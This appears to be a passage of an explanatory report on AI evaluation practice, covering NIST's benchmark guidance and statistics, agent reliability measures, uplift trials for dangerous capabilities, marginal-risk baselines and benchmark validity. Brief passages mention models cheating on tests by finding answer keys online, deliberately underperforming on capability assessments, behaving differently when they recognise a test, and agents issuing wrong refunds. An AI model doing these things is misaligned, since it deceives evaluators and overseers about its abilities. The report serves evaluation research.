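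Marks considers the framework's flexibility part of its value, because organisations tend to turn any fixed process into a checklist. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't help the third hospital. By contrast, *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) recommends standard tools and metrics so that people can compare results. Taylor, who set up NIST's centre for advanced AI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, likewise wants consistent checks against public safety benchmarks.

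Common tests make most sense for dangers that depend little on the customer, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks. For discharge letters, they can produce a nearly useless comparison. A hospital could rank every vendor's model by its score on the same medical exam without learning how many letters leave out a drug. A common scale does not solve the problem either. NIST scored its ARIA examples on the same ten-point scale but warned that comparing them was not meaningful, because each involved a different application and task.

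A fair comparison needs the same task, similar cases and one definition of an error, and organisations can share those while tailoring everything else. CHAI's framework already includes common thresholds, such as an average satisfaction score of at least 4.2 for the health advice chatbot. NIST is also working on both general and context-specific evaluation, and Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media that the agency considers both important (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a common test that will grade models in selected areas on data used only for that test.

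Organisations can also publish their choices with their scores. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a security assessment that records every value judgement in a versioned policy, so assessors can later repeat the assessment under the same rules. The paper's evaluation covered five open-source AI projects. If the first hospital published its definition of a medication error in this way, the second could apply it to its own letters and report that figure beside its preferred one.

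The objection is therefore right about organisations that tailor all their tests and publish only a score. It is much weaker if hospitals agree on a common core, perhaps 200 anonymised cases and one definition of an error, and add tests for their own circumstances. Someone would have to maintain the shared cases and keep them from vendors, who could otherwise tune their assistants to pass.

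## Running and reporting automated benchmarks

A shared test is often a benchmark. Once someone has written the tasks and the scoring rule, a computer can run the test and mark the answers overnight, so benchmark scores are among the cheapest evidence a buyer can get. They are also easy to get wrong and to misread. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guideline on producing them, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). In February it published a report on the statistics (AI 800-3).

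According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guideline is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI. NIST thinks benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but does not offer them as a replacement for other methods. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time.

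NIST took comments on the January draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and had apparently not published a final version by early December. None appeared on the news list of NIST's centre for advanced AI, but that list is incomplete and also omits the January draft. Anyone who claims to follow AI 800-2 is therefore probably following a draft.

### Setting objectives and choosing a benchmark

The draft has nine practices in three parts, which follow the order of the work. Suppose an accounting firm has to choose among three models to answer its staff's questions about value added tax (VAT).

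NIST advises evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result. Accountants choosing a model without this step could run five benchmarks, see that the cheapest model came first on one, and only then decide that this was the benchmark that mattered.

The intended use also affects which statistic a firm needs. An average may be enough if staff check every answer, but if the answers go straight to clients, the firm needs to know how bad the worst ones are. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

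For each benchmark they consider, evaluators should record what it measures and whether that is what they care about or only a proxy. For an accountancy firm choosing a model to advise its staff, a published accountancy exam would be a proxy, because exam questions are complete and carefully worded, while staff type half a sentence about a client's invoice and leave out the date. Recording this difference makes it harder to present an exam mark as a measure of good advice, which would be a failure of construct validity. The firm should also ask whether the exam could have been in the models' training data, since that would inflate their scores.

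The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations thought this first part mattered most. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they asked NIST to add discrimination to the objectives.

### Running the test

Evaluators then design a protocol, which covers the prompts, the settings, the tools available to the model and the scoring method. NIST's draft sets out four principles for this: comparability, external validity (whether the result holds in real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict. Giving all three models the same prompt looks fair, but the wording may suit one of them better than the others. Adjusting the prompt for each model shows more of what each can do, but the scores then depend partly on how hard the evaluator worked on each prompt.

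Reasoning effort, meaning how much a model reasons before it answers, causes a similar difficulty. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost of running the model. If the accountants let one model reason for ten minutes and another for ten seconds, they learn little about which is better at VAT. They should fix the effort at a level they would pay for in daily use and report that level with the score.

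Agent evaluations need further settings because agents use tools and take many steps. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft covers the software around the agent, its budget of time and money, and the conditions for ending an open-ended task. Without a record of these settings, a reader cannot tell whether an agent failed because it could not do the task or because the evaluator stopped it after five minutes.

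Smith reports that NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially consequential. If the VAT questions come from a published exam, a model with a search tool might find the marking scheme and copy it. NIST counts it as cheating when a model solves a task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement", and the resulting score would be weak evidence of how the model handles a question nobody has answered online. Cutting off the internet also has a drawback, because the firm's staff would want the model to look up current tax rates. The accountants could allow access to only the tax authority's website.

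The draft also includes practices for tracking results and debugging, which stop evaluators from mistaking a fault in their own software for a weakness in the model. A scoring program that expects "20%" might mark "20 per cent" wrong. A model that usually writes "per cent" could then lose ten points without making any mistakes about tax. Evaluators couldn't see this from the total score, but someone who read a few of the answers marked wrong would quickly notice.

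### Reporting the result

NIST wants evaluators to report a score with a standard error or a confidence interval, so that readers do not treat a small lead as a real difference. The draft mentions that a model can answer the same question differently each time, and that a different set of questions would have produced a different score. It also warns that the usual calculation may miss other sources of variation, such as the format of the prompt.

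Evaluators should share the details of the evaluation and consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. NIST lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. Outsiders can use these to find errors the evaluator missed, such as the faulty scoring of "20 per cent".

The last practice is to qualify claims. A report should say "The model answered 70% of 100 exam questions on VAT correctly, without internet access" rather than "The model is 70% accurate on tax", because nobody tested the model on income tax or on the questions that staff ask. Salespeople will prefer the shorter claim, so the accountants should ask any vendor that quotes a score for the qualified one.

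### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Even the qualified claim could refer to how well the model does on those 100 questions or how well it would do on the many other questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The estimate can be 70% for both, but the uncertainty differs.

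In an invented example, the accountants ask a model 100 VAT questions, ten times each. On any attempt, the model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of the 50 questions that are easy for it, and a 50% chance for each of the 50 that are hard. Its expected score is 70%.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. The score on a right-or-wrong question has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly.

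- Easy questions: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Hard questions: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- Average variance of one answer: (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17
- Variance of the score, which averages 1,000 answers: 0.17 / 1,000 = 0.00017
- Standard error: √0.00017 ≈ 0.0130
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.0130 ≈ 0.026, or about 2.6 percentage points

For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are a sample, and another sample might have contained more hard ones. The calculation therefore starts from the variance between questions. The model's chance of success is 0.2 above the average on easy questions and 0.2 below it on hard ones. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of each of those chances.

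- Variance from differences in difficulty: 0.2² = 0.04
- Variance from having only ten attempts: 0.17 / 10 = 0.017
- Variance of one question's score: 0.04 + 0.017 = 0.057
- Variance of the average over 100 questions: 0.057 / 100 = 0.00057
- Standard error: √0.00057 ≈ 0.0239
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.0239 ≈ 0.047, or about 4.7 percentage points

If the model scored exactly 70%, the accountants could say that its accuracy on these questions is probably between 67.4% and 72.6%. For VAT questions of this kind in general, the range is 65.3% to 74.7%. They need the second range because their staff will not ask the same 100 questions. The first would be right if only these 100 questions mattered, for example if a regulator had published them as a complete checklist.

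The difference affects how the firm should use its testing budget. With 4,000 answers, it could run the same 100 questions forty times or 400 questions ten times. The first option cuts the margin for generalized accuracy only from 4.7 points to 4.1, while the second cuts it to about 2.3. The margin will stay above 3.9 points however often the firm repeats its 100 questions, because repetition provides no information about questions it never asked.

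It also affects which model looks best. Suppose a second model scores 75% with a similar spread. On the 100 fixed questions, the margin on the difference between the two models is about 3.6 points, so the second model's lead is probably real. On VAT questions in general, the margin would be about 6.6 points if the questions one model found hard were unrelated to those the other found hard, so the lead could be luck. The margin would be smaller if they struggled with the same questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

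Many evaluators run each question once, then divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. In the invented example, this gives √(0.7 × 0.3) / √100 ≈ 0.046, a margin of error of about 9 points. Keller and colleagues consider the method valid but imprecise for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it overstates the uncertainty.

As with the hospital's 300 letters, the margins of error for generalized accuracy hold only if the sampled questions resemble those that will come up in practice.

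### Separating the model from the questions

Keller and colleagues also recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical tool that other fields use often and AI evaluators seldom do. In its simplest form it says:

log-odds of a correct answer = model ability + item effect

An item is a question, and easier questions have higher item effects. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 90% chance of a right answer means odds of 9 and a 50% chance means odds of 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 2.2 and 0. The formula fits the invented example if the model's ability is 1.1 and the item effect is +1.1 for each easy question and −1.1 for each hard one.

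Log-odds are useful because percentages cannot exceed 100. Suppose a better model has an ability of 2.1, one unit more than the first model's. Its log-odds are 3.2 on the easy questions and 1.0 on the hard ones, so it answers about 96% and 73% of them correctly. This gain adds 6 percentage points on the easy questions, which the first model nearly always got right, and 23 on the hard ones. An evaluator who looked only at the easy questions might conclude that the two models were almost equal.

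The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each AI model but treats the item effects as random draws from a wider population of questions. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the predicted success rate over that population. Converting the ability directly into a percentage would instead give the success rate on a question of middling difficulty. An ability of 1.1, for example, converts to 75%, whereas the average over easy and hard questions is 70%.

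The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. Evaluators usually assume that item effects follow a bell curve, but in the invented example they fall into two clumps. NIST acknowledges that the method assumes more than simple averaging does, but says it also offers some ways to check the assumptions. The accountants in the example would see the two clumps if they plotted the estimated effects.

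Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different margins of error. For generalized accuracy, the single-run average had the widest margins, averaging over repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model had the narrowest. So the method would rarely change a headline score much, but it could help a buyer decide whether one model is really better than another.

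It also showed that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. People and AI models may have trouble with different questions, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. Estimates of question difficulty can also help identify faulty questions. If strong models keep failing a question that looks simple, an evaluator should check the answer key.

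Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show that similar average scores can come from different patterns of results. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the penguin task varied more from question to question, but were more consistent when a model repeated the same question than on the logic task, where models were more likely to get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

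### When accuracy hides unreliable agents

The Princeton researchers who commented on AI 800-2 consider that kind of inconsistency a serious problem for agents. They praised the draft's structure but objected that it concentrates on what models can do and treats reliability as secondary. Their evidence comes from their own study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026).

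Two agents that prepare VAT returns for the accountants might each have an accuracy of 70%. The first always succeeds with 70 of the firm's 100 clients and always fails with the other 30. Once the firm knows which 30, perhaps those who trade abroad, it can have a person prepare their returns. The second has the 90% and 50% success rates from the earlier example, so any client's return might be wrong this month and right the next, and the firm has to check them all.

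Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a score for outcome consistency. They score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is how often the agent succeeds on it, and average the scores over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 because its *p* is always 1 or 0. The second scores (0.8)² = 0.64 on the easy tasks and 0 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.32.

This is one of twelve measures. The researchers group them under four properties they took from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes.

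| Property | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions, order of actions, and use of time and money across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after a technical fault, a change in data format or a rephrased request, against normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its actual successes and failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is |

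An agent that completes 70% of tasks normally and 56% when users phrase the same requests differently scores 56 / 70 = 0.8 for robustness to wording. One of the predictability measures is the researchers' version of the Brier score, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always reports 90% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.75. An agent with the same accuracy that is certain of each success and expects each failure scores 1, and it could ask a person for help when it expects to fail.

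In their comment to NIST, the researchers reported more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. They ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but harmlessly rewording a request could make them fail. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. The later version of the paper, which covered 15 models and two benchmarks, reached the same general conclusion.

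One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service. When the researchers examined the transcripts, they found that the most common violation in every model was an incorrect charge or refund. The final accuracy score would not have shown this, because it counts a wrong refund and a badly formatted reply as one failure each.

The researchers also found errors in τ-bench's own grading. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. After they removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. Some of the unreliability that such studies report may therefore come from the benchmark.

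The researchers call the results preliminary, and models released since late 2025 may behave differently. The claim that reliability is independent of capability is too strong for some of the measures. An agent with 98% accuracy fails so rarely that it cannot score below about 0.92 for outcome consistency, however its failures are distributed. The score is more informative for agents with middling accuracy.

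The safety score has a similar weakness. To calculate it, you multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from one. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks and commits no other violations would score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere don't hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. The accountants would do better to read the list of violations.

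The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, which may be poor value if someone on staff reads every answer before using it. The request seems right for unsupervised agents, such as one that files returns on its own, because a single run cannot show whether an agent would succeed again. The researchers also want reports to say whether the results support supervised or unsupervised use. An accuracy of 90% might be enough for a supervised assistant but far too low for an unsupervised agent.

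### The international network's guide

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, another guide for outside evaluators. The network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guide was the network's first best-practice document, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from its British member, the AI Security Institute.

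The guide builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and repeatedly refers readers to it for details. It gives the same advice on defining objectives, documenting benchmarks and controlling costs, but is more specific about comparability. Evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they may prompt the models differently if they want to see the best each can do.

The guide's main addition concerns capability elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. An evaluator who repeatedly tunes the prompt and scores the model on the same questions will end up with a prompt fitted to those questions and a score that is too high. To prevent this, the guide recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with 2 to 5 questions, tune the prompt on 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only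 once, for the final score.

That would make the accountants' estimate less precise. If they kept 25 of their 100 questions for the final score and ran each ten times, the margin for generalized accuracy would grow from 4.7 points to about 9.4. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in the exploratory and tuning sets typically matters more than their share of the total. A small firm might reasonably tune on 20 questions and keep 80 for the final score.

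Some errors don't show in a total score. When another language model marks the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human ones. Providers may run a model in a cheaper, weaker form, so evaluators should check early results against published scores and investigate large gaps. Models may also behave differently when the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators should report any signs in the transcripts that a model recognised the test, although it may have done so without mentioning it.

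The guide is narrower than NIST's draft. It leaves out the interpretation of results, which takes up much of the draft's third part, though it does tell evaluators to report uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that in February the network had agreed on some principles for reporting, such as describing each evaluation separately and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, or on how much evaluators should publish when their methods could help someone misuse a model.

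The guide also excludes building new tests, red teaming, assessments that need specialist expertise, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It does not cover human uplift or open-world evaluations. The guide says many of its practices also apply to agents, but it leaves agent evaluation out of scope and refers readers to NIST's draft and to Rabanser and colleagues, among others. UK AISI says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

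## Testing for dangerous capabilities and human uplift

A benchmark tests a model on its own. Whether the model would help someone do harm also depends on who uses it and what that person could have done without it, so researchers also measure human uplift, the difference the model makes to people's performance.

A model that answers 90% of the questions in a biology exam correctly might still be of little help to a beginner who wants to misuse biology. The beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and a search engine might have given them the same facts. They would also need a laboratory, practical skill and materials that suppliers refuse to sell. But a model with a lower score could still be dangerous, because it might fail the hardest questions yet be able to explain the steps at which beginners usually give up.

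Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. Evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on how developers test for dangerous capabilities, notes that these exercises cover only limited aspects of real attacks.

### How an uplift trial works

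Uplift studies are designed like drug trials. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model, while the control group can use only existing tools such as internet search. The Frontier Model Forum says participants can work entirely on computers or in a "wet lab", where they handle real biological materials.

Like firms that choose to follow a standard, people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. If researchers randomly assign who gets the model, such differences tend to even out, and the researchers can attribute any remaining difference in the groups' results to the model, within a margin for chance.

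In an invented trial, 110 beginners have a week to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. With the model, 22 of 55 people succeed (40%). With internet search alone, 11 of 55 succeed (20%). The estimated uplift is the difference, 20 percentage points. Its uncertainty comes from both groups:

- Variance of the success rate with the model: 0.4 × 0.6 / 55 ≈ 0.0044
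- Variance of the success rate without it: 0.2 × 0.8 / 55 ≈ 0.0029
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.0044 + 0.0029) ≈ 0.085
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.085 ≈ 0.17, or about 17 percentage points

The true uplift is therefore probably between 3 and 37 points. The model seems to help, but a developer that would accept an uplift of 3 points but not 37 still doesn't know what to do. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 615 people in each group.

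Trials are even less informative when success is rare, as one hopes it is for dangerous tasks. If nobody in a group of 55 succeeded with the model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 50 out of every 1,000 people who tried.

### What goes wrong in practice

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. (RCTs are randomised controlled trials.) They approached 53 people and held the interviews in July and August 2025. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, despite several attempts to reach more, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of outside researchers.

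The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one randomised trials. Six concerned biology, and seven concerned worst-case misuse at least in part. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, the same number as in the invented trial. Only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 110 participants that only counts successes can detect only a large effect.

Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems, most of which also occur in other kinds of trials. They rated only one as specific to language models, which is that the model can change during the study. An AI provider may update a model or its safety filters without telling anyone, whereas a drug company does not alter the pill halfway through a trial. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer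 available. If the model in the invented trial had changed halfway through, the 40% might be an average of 50% before the update and 30% after it, and so would not be accurate for either version.

Researchers can avoid model changes during a study if the provider guarantees a fixed version, but this makes them dependent on a company with an interest in the result.

Users' skill also changes. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Researchers can measure participants' skill beforehand, spread skilled users evenly between the groups or train everyone first. A trial with untrained participants shows what people can do with the model today. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know what people will be able to do in a few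 years, with more practice, and a trial with trained participants probably gives a better estimate of that.

The uplift measured for a model depends on what the control group can use. Some researchers allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. Choosing a control group has also become harder because AI is now part of so many everyday tools that it is unclear what working without it means.

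People in the control group may also cheat. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose ten of the 55 people in the invented control group did so, and this raised their chance of success from 20% to 40%. The group's expected success rate would rise to about 24%, and the apparent uplift would fall from 20 points to about 16. The study would then understate how dangerous the model is.

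Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty after the study so that researchers could exclude people who admitted to cheating. Preventing cheating is better than excluding cheaters afterward, because they may have been the most determined participants, and excluding them would leave the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. Prizes for success make cheating harder to prevent, but they also make participants try as hard as a real attacker might.

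Real attackers don't volunteer for uplift trials, so researchers recruit students or professionals whose motives and skills differ from those of attackers. Researchers also have to limit the task, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. Participants also know whether they have the AI, unlike patients in a placebo-controlled trial, so some of the measured effect may come from their expectations of it.

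Readers often can't judge how serious these problems were in a given study. Of the 16 studies, nine had been published, four were under review, and interviewees expected the other three to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. Developers' own reports can be so brief that they leave out whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving the details to a limited group of readers when full publication would be risky. An advisory board of subject experts could help decide what is safe to release.

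They conclude that no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe, and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. This is sound advice, but hard to follow before a release. A realistic study of a long task can take months or years, and by the time it ends, the model it tested may no longer be the one people use. To repeat the study on a newer model, researchers would have to recruit new participants, which a benchmark does not require.

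Common tasks and conventions would at least make the results easier to combine, and the interviewees asked for both. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on the initial public draft of its guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). Researchers who have had a model change in the middle of a trial can use the comment period to tell NIST what they would need from providers.

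### How developers choose their tests

Developers do not run a full trial on every model. They begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model, why, and by what steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several firms now do this for cyberattacks and use the results to design their tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which draws mainly on Forum members' practices, describes three kinds of assessment.

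A relative-capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. If the new model does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is safe enough too. If it performs about as well as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards.

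These comparisons take few resources, and developers can start them during training by measuring how well the model predicts scientific text. But developers can't use them to rule out dangerous capabilities in their most capable model, because it outperforms all the models available for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest gains without deeper testing if the model is clearly far from a dangerous level. Close to that level, a small rise in a benchmark score could reflect a meaningful increase in danger.

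A low score can also mislead. The model may have refused to answer, deliberately underperformed, or gained an ability that the benchmark doesn't test. For instance, a model that has gained the ability to interpret video might help a beginner in a laboratory even though its exam results are mediocre.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a step that stops most people from causing severe harm, and evaluators test whether the model would enable them to complete it. For example, suppose a task has five independent steps, and a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 1% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. A model would raise this only to 1% if it made the first four steps certain, but to 33% if it instead raised the chance of completing the last step to 50%.

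Evaluators often run these tests on a version of the model that refuses less, since attackers may get around the public version's refusals. They then compare the results with those of human experts, such as virologists answering questions about failed experiments. If beginners using the model still perform well below the experts, developers may conclude that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this conclusion assumes only people close to expert level are dangerous.

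The experts may also have picked the wrong step. Even if they picked the right one, an attacker could combine a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out, when neither would be enough alone. New tools may also later enable the same model to complete a step it failed in testing. The Forum therefore recommends leaving a safety margin or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

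A threat-simulation assessment is a longer, more realistic uplift trial in which participants attempt a large part of a simulated harmful scenario, with or without the model. Because the task covers so much of the scenario, the result doesn't depend on experts having found the right bottleneck. Developers can also use the simulation to test whether their proposed safeguards would be adequate. It is difficult to make the task realistic but still safe, and to recruit enough people to measure the effect.

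The Forum suggests that developers could use the three kinds of test in order from cheapest to most expensive and stop once one shows that the risk is low enough, though in practice the tests often overlap. This reserves the expensive trials for the models that most need them, but it also means that developers could clear a model because of a poor benchmark before anyone has watched a person use it. To address this, the Forum suggests sending borderline models for further assessment and running some uplift studies even when the cheaper tests don't call for them. Those extra studies are worth the money because they are the best check on whether the cheaper tests work.

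### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A developer that has measured uplift still has to decide how much is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers' safety policies usually set two thresholds. The first is a capability that could enable extreme harm, and a developer whose model reaches it has to add safeguards. The second is how safe the model must be, with those safeguards, before the developer releases it or trains it further.

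Many developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of tools and information already available. If 40% of beginners completed a dangerous biology task with a model and 39% with a search engine, keeping the model from the public would prevent very little harm. It could also prevent a great deal of useful work, because the same knowledge of biology helps people who develop drugs. The Frontier Model Forum wants NIST's TEVV standard to cover marginal risk and says the comparison should include non-AI tools as well as other AI.

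The dispute is whether earlier AI models should count as "already available". Suppose 20% of beginners succeed with internet search alone, and a developer will release a model only if it adds no more than 10 percentage points. The developer then produces four models in turn.

| Model | Success rate | Added to what was available just before | Added to internet search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 8 points | 8 points |
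| B | 36% | 8 points | 16 points |
| C | 44% | 8 points | 24 points |
| D | 52% | 8 points | 32 points |

All four models pass if the baseline changes with each release, but only model A passes if the baseline is fixed at internet search. The Forum calls the gradual rise in risk "risk creep", and an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called it a "boiling frog" problem.

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Forum points out that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If anyone can download model C from a competitor, holding back model D prevents only the last 8 points of uplift. After a few years, hardly anyone may be without AI, which would make a comparison with people who have none unrealistic. A moving baseline would let the Forum's members release more models, but the Forum states the objection to it clearly and treats the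 question as open.

Whether an earlier model belongs in the baseline depends largely on how available it is. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it belongs there. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is different, because the developer can still withdraw it or add safeguards. If two companies each cite the other's hosted model as the reason their own adds no risk, both models stay on the market and neither company takes responsibility for the total risk.

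The moving baseline shows what one release would change, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to go ahead. A government deciding whether to tighten security at laboratories needs the fixed baseline, which shows how far the danger has grown since some earlier date. Developers could report both if their trials include a group without AI and a group with an older model.

Most trials are small, which is another reason to keep the group without AI. With 55 people in each group, the margin of error on a comparison between model B and model A would be about 17 points, so an 8-point increase would usually be indistinguishable from chance. The developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift over the previous model" at every release. A trial of the same size comparing model D with internet search would almost certainly detect the 32-point difference.

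## Disputes over whether the tests are adequate

An evaluator can mislead readers about what a model will do even after recruiting enough people, running enough questions and calculating every margin of error correctly. The questions might measure the wrong ability, or the model might have seen the answers during training. Many critics who raise these problems build tests themselves, and some work for NIST.

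### Benchmarks that measure the wrong thing

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on construct validity. It reviews 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it was meant to measure, chose tasks, scored answers and justified its conclusions. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas.

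| Good practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Giving evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Choosing at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even where authors gave a definition, other researchers would dispute it in 47.8% of cases. Tests of "harmlessness" were a typical example. One developer might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, while another counts insults. Both could publish a harmlessness score, but a buyer could not meaningfully compare the two.

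Reusing old questions can limit what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it would perform with larger numbers. Strict answer formats can also distort a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, a standard layout for data, and a model that finds the right answer but misplaces a bracket may get no marks. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and letting the model try again.

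Psychologists have long checked such tests by comparing them with one another. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and scores on either should correlate less with scores on a trivia quiz (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks. Only 35.2% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison with similar benchmarks.

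The review left out tests that companies released without formal peer review, which include some of the most influential ones. Its percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A missing justification doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, since its developers may have made sensible choices without explaining them.

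Often a test is sound but the claim based on it is too broad. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but were less sure of it as evidence of logical reasoning more broadly. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on NIST's website by Keller, Steed and Bergman, similarly distinguishes "mathematical reasoning" from accuracy at answering mathematics problems. An evaluator can correct that kind of overstatement by changing one sentence. Repairing a test of something like safety is much harder, because people disagree about what the word covers.

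### Questions that leak into training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmarks are also published. Suppose the accountants from the earlier example test a model on 100 VAT questions, 30 of which were in its training data. The model gets all 30 right from memory and 60% of the other 70, so it scores 72%. A rival model trained on none of the questions scores 65%. The accountants would choose the first model, although the second is better at questions outside its training data.

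Bean and colleagues consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, which suggests that some had memorised parts of the original. Contamination can also happen without copying, because developers keep the techniques that raise their scores on a popular benchmark, and over the years their models come to suit that particular benchmark.

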